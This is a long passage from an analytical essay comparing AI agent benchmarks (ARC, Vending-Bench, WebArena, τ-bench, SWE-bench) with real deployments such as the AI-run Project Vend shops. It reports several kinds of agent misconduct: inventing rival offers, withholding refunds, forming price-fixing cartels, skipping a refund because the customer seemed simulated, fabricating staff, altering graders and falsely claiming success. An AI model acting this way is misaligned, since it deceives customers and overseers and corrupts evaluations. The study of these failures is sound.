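Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for model size, model family and performance on tests unrelated to common sense. None of the correlations remained statistically significant, though 23 models are few for so many controls. The commonsense scores still helped predict performance on some tasks for model families that the researchers had left out. Versions of the benchmarks with fewer ambiguous or flawed questions predicted no better than the originals.

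These results cover smaller and older models, and the eight tasks are short language problems rather than jobs. But the results are evidence against assuming that familiar content makes a test predictive. The commonsense benchmarks involve people, objects and plans, yet their scores gave little help in picking a model for a closely related task.

### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI describes two ways benchmark scores could rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at all sorts of tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

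If the deep view is right, a developer can't raise a model's score on ARC's grid puzzles without also making it better at work, and the fourth premise of the argument against ARC fails. If the contingent view is right, ARC scores and performance at work rise together only as long as developers keep improving both. A developer who trained heavily on puzzles would then raise a model's ARC score without a matching improvement at work.

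Tables of scores look much the same in either case. Epoch considers the Claudiness dimension slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be a waste if one ability carried over to everything. Epoch acknowledges that such training might still generalise well.

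Results on freelance projects also give some support to the contingent view. The Center for AI Safety finds that agents do not succeed less often on projects that take people longer, as we would expect if all projects fell on a single scale of difficulty. Agents can finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. There could still be a single scale if hours of human work are a poor measure of how hard a project is for an AI model.

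### What else improves when a model trains on puzzles

To learn more than a table of scores can show, researchers can train a model on puzzles alone and then measure what else it gets better at.

Training a model on puzzles or games often improves its mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose later training consisted entirely of constraint puzzles, in which the solver looks for an arrangement that meets a set of conditions, as in sudoku. It reports that the model then solved more hard mathematics problems when given several attempts at each. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model that learned to play simple visual games such as Snake also got better at mathematics. A game about rotating objects helped most with questions about angles and lengths, so what carried over seems to have depended partly on the game.

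Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, carried over from the games to mathematics better than supervised training on the same game data did. The model's answers grew longer during training, so the rewards may have taught it a general habit of working through problems at greater length. If so, large reasoning models would have less to gain from this training, because they already work that way.

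*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training a small model on puzzles improved its mathematics but not its coding. This bears on the claim that ARC foretold the rise of coding agents, because if puzzle practice doesn't improve coding, ARC scores and coding ability may have risen together because developers were training models for both. However, the result comes from one small model and a different kind of puzzle from ARC's.

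*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks from one category, such as algebra or games, and tested it on another task from the same category. Performance improved in every category, but this shows only that training on some tasks helps with closely related ones.

Ning and colleagues come closest to testing what ARC is supposed to measure, because they used puzzles with hidden rules. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 22 path-drawing games and rewarded it mainly for each level it solved. They then tested it on 17 private games whose rules had not appeared in training. Out of 1,700 levels, the model solved 67 before training and 122 after, an increase from about 4% to 7%.

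They also gave the trained model four tests from outside the puzzle world:

- Its accuracy at deciphering invented codes rose by 4.8 percentage points.
- Its success at working out the laws of simulated physical systems rose by 3.4 points.
- The share of possible rules that it managed to eliminate in its first five experiments rose by 2.3 points.
- Its tendency to choose tests that could prove its own theory wrong rose by 6.1 points, although this gain could be due to chance.

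The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2. So training on hidden-rule grids can improve performance on other tasks, which is evidence against the idea that such puzzles exercise only a narrow skill. But Ning and colleagues overstate the result when they call it transfer to "real-world tasks", because all four tests are about discovering hidden rules or checking hypotheses, and none includes a customer, a deadline or a vague request.

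Ning and colleagues cite a study by Hu and others in which reinforcement learning on the video games Sokoban and Tetris improved a model's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task that is a little closer to everyday work. But none of the training studies described here tested models on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

The results may also depend on how capable the model already is. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve when trained on the same path-drawing games. Providing the rules of some of these games in plain language raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, but raised the untrained 27-billion-parameter model's score only from 8.0 to 10.1. Opus 5 mainly lacked the rules, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model could barely use them. Puzzle training might therefore teach these two models different things, and a four-point gain in one is a poor basis for estimating the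 gain in the other.

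## A simulated vending business and a real one

Researchers can seldom compare a simulator's results with those of the business it imitates, because few developers run both. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents, has done so. In February 2025 it published Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. By the end of March, Andon Labs and Anthropic had put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment they called Project Vend.

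### How the simulator works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email and waits a few days for delivery. It then stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would do the physical work. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

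The suppliers are partly real. Only wholesalers that actually exist answer emails, and GPT-4o writes their replies using online information about the company.

The simulation uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, the daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a cola sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the effect is proportional, raising the price by 25% to $2.50 cuts sales by 37.5%, to 6.25 cans. With a wholesale price of $1, daily profit falls from $10 to about $9.40. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, then adds random noise.

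A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Some of this resembles ARC, because the demand formula is a hidden rule that an agent can partly infer. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the one human player never noticed.

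But the agent also has to know roughly what things cost, recognise a bad deal and pursue the same goal for months. Even recent models can fail at this in ways a grid puzzle would not reveal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a later version of the test, Opus 4.8 once sent more than $9,000 to a supplier selling an overpriced "membership". It also accepted wholesale prices about twice those its predecessor negotiated.

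### Large differences between runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play once. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the average share of a run completed before sales stopped for good.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
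| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money, but it made money in only three of its five runs. In its worst run, it sold nothing and lost twelve daily fees. The person got through only 67 simulated days in five hours, so they had less time to build up a profit than the better models.

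The averages also overstate how well the models did because they include unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most successful run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage.

Runs usually failed after a supplier emailed an expected delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but the agents often treated the error as a crisis. Sonnet declared its business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

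Limited memory doesn't fully explain these failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its working memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory.

### Later versions

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that covers a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other.

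Newer models don't always score higher. Opus 4.7 led Vending-Bench 2 in mid-2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) attributes Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic removing training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, developers can raise a vending score by training for it, much as they can with ARC.

Memory may also have played a part. Opus 4.8 did better at high reasoning effort than at maximum effort, where it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it forgot more as a result. How a harness handles memory can therefore affect results on this test as well as on ARC-AGI-3.

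Claude Opus 5 later set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. The figures may not be fully comparable because TechRepublic describes a run with rival agents.

A final balance gives little information about how the agent earned it. Opus 5 reached its record partly by inventing rival offers to bargain with suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulator, tries to address the limits of a final balance by also scoring separate parts of the job.

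### The first real shop

The shop in Anthropic's office was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the email tool could not send real emails, so the shop's suppliers were still simulated. The biggest change from the simulator was that the customers were now people who could talk to the agent.

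Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one customer pointed out that a 25% employee discount was unwise because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

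Claudius also made some mistakes without anyone persuading it. It set prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the resulting losses caused the shop's steepest fall in value. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected, it sent Anthropic's security team several alarmed emails. It eventually decided the whole thing had been an April Fools' joke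 and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### Which failures the simulator predicted

By August 2025 Andon Labs was running seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The table compares published failures in the simulations with those in real shops up to the end of 2025.

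| Failure | Simulator | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Panic over a small setback | Yes | Yes |
| Prices set too low | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoning the business | Common in the first version | Not reported |
| Discounts on request | Impossible in the first version | Frequent |
| Inventing staff or tools to satisfy a customer | Not reported | Yes |
| Claiming to have a human body | Not reported | Yes |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Yes, in later versions | Not reported |
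| Refunds | Sometimes withheld | Often too generous |

The simulator was best at predicting that agents would panic. In one real deployment, Andon Labs staff were slow to handle some refunds. After about half an hour without a response, the agent acting as chief executive wrote about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", which sounded very similar to Haiku's threats to its supplier in the simulation. The agent also created large numbers of useless notes and tasks.

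The simulator didn't reveal the agents' willingness to give things away because its first version had no customers who could ask for discounts. It used a formula that reduced sales as prices rose. In one of the real shops, Claude Sonnet 4 sold store credit at a fiftieth of its value, agreeing to give a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

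Fabrications often had a similar cause. When asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b invented a four-person pricing team and, when pressed, named its members. Such an invention pleases the customer, whereas newer agents in the simulator invented competing offers to get better prices from suppliers and so raise their own profit. Someone who had seen only the simulation could easily have worried about fabrication for profit rather than fabrication to please customers.

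Refunds differ in the same way, perhaps partly because agents can tell when a customer is simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. The agents with generous refund policies in the real business were also older models, so the difference may come partly from the models.

Other failures seen in the simulation had little chance to occur in the office. The agents had no competing shops to fix prices with. An agent that stopped working would have received messages from customers and staff, while the simulator sent only an automatic reminder to continue.

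Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result in the simulator would have been a poor forecast of the shop's finances. The variation between its runs was more informative, since an agent that sometimes quadruples its money and sometimes contacts the FBI is clearly not ready to run a shop alone. Even this comparison is loose, because the first shop used Sonnet 3.7, which the original study did not test.

### Better tools and a less successful manager

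The second phase of the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent got software to track customers and orders, a web browser to compare prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It could also always see what it had paid for each product. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. It had always been able to search for prices, so part of the improvement came from making it use that ability.

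Adding an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cancelled some of the benefit. The manager and the shopkeeper also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

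The models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The agent also faced less pressure than before, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pushing for discounts.

Customers could still mislead Claudius with new tricks. The agents agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, then dropped it when an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

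Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second phase's success therefore depended partly on who the customers were.

### A street shop and a café

Petersson says vending machines eventually became too easy for the agents, so Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses but says the employees were satisfied.

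In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of a lateness policy it had written itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed and carried out the decision, and that such agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Similar problems appeared in the first simulator, where agents forgot orders and o3-mini sometimes waited from one day to the next.

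Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. Its first manager, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost money and agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better. It was harder to manipulate, but it concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, when the café had never opened at any other time.

This change of manager is the closest thing to a test of whether the simulator ranks models correctly. GPT-5.5 was third on Vending-Bench 2 and Gemini was not in the top three, which fits what happened in the café. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores had been nearly the same. But this is only one café, and Gemini faced unusual demand after the publicity around the café's opening.

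### Human help, unusual customers and commercial interests

The agents had less independence in the real businesses than in the simulated ones. People placed the final orders, which stopped one agent from reselling MacBooks for $5 each to someone impersonating an Andon Labs employee. Without that check, the losses could have been much larger, so an unsupervised agent would likely do worse than these shops did.

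The office customers, however, were unusually difficult. Andon Labs says that people tried to trick its agents several times a day at each location, and concedes that this may have made the tests less realistic. An ordinary shop would probably get fewer such attempts, although the people making them could have more to gain.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from companies with something to gain. Andon Labs's business is evaluating agents, and in September it announced it was opening its platform to others. Anthropic sells the model that ran most of the shops. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the company behind it. Both companies have published many embarrassing failures, which makes it less likely that they are hiding bad results. But funny failures also attract publicity, so the published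 incidents may not be typical.

Petersson acknowledges that single incidents can't show how often a failure would happen, and Andon Labs has begun using simulation to find out. The company copies a real business, including the agent's whole history, and continues from that point with simulated events. It first used this method on a radio station where Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Over 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused, though with so few trials their true rate of playing it could still be as high as 11%.

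Because the agent remembers a real business, it is much less likely to suspect a simulation, at least for the first few turns. The method should therefore work best for single decisions, such as whether to grant a discount. Predicting a year's profit would still require simulated customers who behave like real ones.

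## Simulated websites, customers and code reviews checked against real ones

Besides the vending business, researchers have checked three other kinds of realistic test against reality: using websites, serving customers and repairing software. The comparisons help show how well tests that resemble real work predict real performance.

### Copied websites and live ones

WebArena is a set of imitation websites that an agent operates through a browser. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it includes an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, a system for editing web pages and a map, with 812 tasks in all. Researchers host the sites themselves, so every agent sees the same products and reviews. On a real shop, products and reviews change often, and the right answers change with them, which is why *WebChoreArena* (2025) builds its own tasks on WebArena's copies.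 Live sites also block suspected bots and restrict access by region, as *WebHarbor* (2026) points out, and tests on them seldom cover tasks that require logging in.

*WebForge* (2026) calls simulated web environments like WebArena "sterile" because they have no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. A simulated site can also look right while its search or booking system works differently from the original's. *ClawBench* (2026) describes this lack of realism as a trade-off for reproducibility.

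In *An Illusion of Progress?*, the best-known test on live sites, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites and had people judge every attempt. Four agents completed 28% to 31% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%.

These scores were far below the success rates of close to 90% that the developers of Operator and of an agent called Browser Use had each reported on WebVoyager, an earlier test that also used live websites rather than copies. On the new tasks, Browser Use succeeded 30.0% of the time and Operator about twice as often, though a buyer who relied on WebVoyager would have thought the two agents about equally good.

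WebVoyager's scores are unreliable even though it uses real websites. It covers only 15 sites, and many of its tasks have shortcuts. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 22% of a sample of their own tasks. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark tasks as solved when agents wrongly reported success.

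WebArena's scoring also has problems. It relies mainly on fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent's answer contains a certain phrase. Xue and colleagues reprint results from a study by Lù and others in which people judged the same attempts.

| Model | WebArena success by fixed rules | WebArena success by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% |
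| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% |

The rules missed many successes and ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while human judges put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Judged by people, Claude 3.7 did about as well on the copied sites (55.1%) as the Claude 3.7 agent did on live sites (56.3%). This may be a coincidence, because the tasks and the software around the model were different. But Claude's WebArena score differed by 24 points between rules and human judges, which suggests that the scoring method can matter at least as much as whether the sites are copies or real.

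None of these studies ran the same agents through the same tasks on both a copied site and its original. This would be awkward because tasks on live sites go out of date. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older collection, 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They also had to leave out sites that use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block bots, although an agent doing real work would run into them.

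Newer projects try to make simulated websites more realistic. *WebForge* fills its generated sites with real product information and adds pop-ups and delays. *WebHarbor* tries to reproduce both how particular sites look and how they respond to an agent.

### Simulated customers and real people

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. Another language model plays the customer, with instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, a program checks whether the records are exactly as they should be and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. In a later version, τ²-bench, the customer can take actions as well.

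In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept everything else the same. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. They tend to start by giving a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a real customer may just ask for help with a return. The table compares GPT-4o playing the customer with the human participants.

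| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Using a more capable model does not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues simply told GPT-5-mini to behave more as the people had, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

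*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the customer can move an agent's score by almost nine percentage points. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded on 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then repeated 18 of the shop tasks with people in place of the simulated customers. They had chosen three tasks at each level of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in simulation to those it always completed, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which is fairly close. But the agent completed 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of attempts at those it had completed 60% of the time.

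Chance may explain the improvement on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five runs each, and an agent that fails all five may have been a little unlucky. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so a second round of simulations should, if anything, give a result above 60%.

The average also hides differences between customers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could easily miss these differences.

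Errors by the simulated customer may not show up in the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, in a task meant to test whether the agent would collect that information. The agent still passes, and its score doesn't show that it skipped that step.

τ-bench's check on the records also agrees poorly with customers' own opinions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They considered it a success in about 67% of those marked as passes. So the program's verdict gave almost no information about whether the customer would be satisfied.

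Customers can also misjudge an agent. They may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the participants were only playing a role. A shop needs separate measures of whether its customers are satisfied and whether the agent followed its policy, rather than a single pass mark.

Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the ranking.

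### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench consists of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that existing features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

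In practice, a change has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 changes by AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%.

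Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not really fix the problem.

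The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because they had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally respond to the maintainers' comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well write more acceptable code.

The tests did not show differences in code quality between models. On the 95 problems in METR's study, 61 changes by GPT-5 passed the tests, as did 60 by Claude Opus 4 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality. The tests did reflect improvement over a longer period, since both the test scores and the maintainers' scores rose as newer models came out. There is weak evidence that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly.

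Tests can also reject correct solutions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that did not appear in the problem report, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

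Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. It has since added the label "Flawed" to its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. METR found less of a problem with correct work being rejected. Maintainers in its study reviewed failed changes for 27 of the problems and would have accepted a change for only one. A model's work can be wrong even when a task's test is unfair, which may partly explain the difference.

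OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem reports from memory. In one task, the tests required a setting that the problem report didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted only months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. A model could pass a broken task if the tests check too little, or if it guesses what the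 tests require or remembers the original fix.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Scoring faults and shortcuts

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Some of the tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then to leave the records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

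Zhu and colleagues use two conditions to find such faults. The first, task validity, requires that an agent be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The silent agent's passes violate this condition because the agent knows nothing about airline tickets. The second, outcome validity, requires that a pass mean the agent succeeded. SWE-bench violates it whenever a wrong fix gets through the tests.

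A check of ten widely used agent benchmarks found each kind of fault in seven of them. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work. Another benchmark, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated models' abilities by 31 percentage points because it tried their code on too few kinds of input. Faulty text matching raised scores on WebArena by 5.2%, though human judges found that WebArena's rules also miss many successes.

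A final score rarely reveals these problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Logs have shown agents finding the answers to security challenges in online blogs and altering the program that grades them. They have also shown agents failing for reasons unrelated to their ability. In some benchmarks, errors in using the tools account for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raises the score by over 10%.

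Kirgis and colleagues applied the method to τ-bench's airline tasks, counting a task as passed only if the agent completed it in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the best agents' results by nearly 50%. The benchmark can therefore give too low a score to an agent that does the job well, as well as give credit to one that does nothing.

Logs also show how serious a failure was, which a pass-or-fail score does not. A coding agent may fail because it made a small typing error or because it deleted a whole branch of the project's code, and only the deletion should worry its owner. In customer-service tests, some agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

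ARC's exact answer key avoids many of these faults, though not the unintended rules that the ConceptARC study found behind some correct grids.

### What realism adds and what it loses

These tests give agents the vocabulary, rules and tools of a real job. An agent on τ-bench has to know what a non-refundable ticket is and apply a written policy to it, and an agent on SWE-bench has to navigate code that people wrote over many years. Grid puzzles are designed not to require this kind of knowledge.

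Some of the information an agent needs is also known only to someone else. The customer knows which order they want to return and why, and the agent has to ask. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games also start without knowing the rules, but they can discover them without anyone's help.

When an AI agent fails at a realistic task, someone who knows the job can often see what went wrong. More than half of Operator's errors on live websites involved filters or sorting, and it often ignored numerical or date limits. A travel agent would recognise these mistakes, know what problems they cause and check for them. A finding that a model misunderstood a moving mirror in a grid game is harder to use.

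But realism makes it harder to tell why an agent failed. An agent that fails to book a flight may have planned badly, misread the page or misunderstood the policy. Or the simulated customer may have left something out, or the site may have stopped responding. Fewer things can go wrong in a grid puzzle, although the memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 show that the software around a model can distort a puzzle score too.

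Memorised answers are also harder to keep out of tests based on real work. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, which AI developers also use to train their models. The designers of a grid puzzle can invent new tasks and keep them private, but the solution to a real problem in a well-known project is usually already public. Test designers can avoid this by using private projects, or by paying more to have professionals write new tasks.

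Realistic tests seldom have an exact answer key either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulated worlds, separates abstract worlds such as logic puzzles, which follow formal rules, from digital and social ones such as websites and conversations. It notes that what happens next in a textual world often depends on background knowledge, and that there is rarely a single right continuation. For example, a customer could answer the same question in many ways. The test's designer has to choose a few acceptable outcomes or ask a judge, and either choice can introduce errors.

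Comparing agents with ordinary people is also harder. Members of the public can attempt an ARC puzzle without training, so a low human score suggests that the puzzle may be too difficult. People complete about 78% of WebArena's tasks, but *WebATLAS* (2025) treats the remainder as a sign that many of the tasks are impossible. An untrained person would solve almost none of SWE-bench's tasks even if they were well designed, so professional programmers are needed to check them.

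All this makes realistic tests labor-intensive. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to check one agent, and OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of its 138 tasks. The computing can cost less than it does for grids. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the ten highest-scoring runs on the 300 live-website tasks of Xue and colleagues cost between $171 and $1,610 each, whereas GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000. The cheapest of the ten website runs also had the highest score, 42.3%.

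### Which jobs the tests cover

A realistic test can predict performance in one job but be a poor guide to others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to kinds of work, and its choices agreed well with those of human reviewers.

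Most of the tasks fall under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. The tests include few tasks from other fields where people also do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour work that is easy to describe and easy to check. Programming is both, while it may take a year to find out whether a manager's decision was right. If so, agent benchmarks give the least information about the jobs where employers would find an agent's mistakes hardest to spot.

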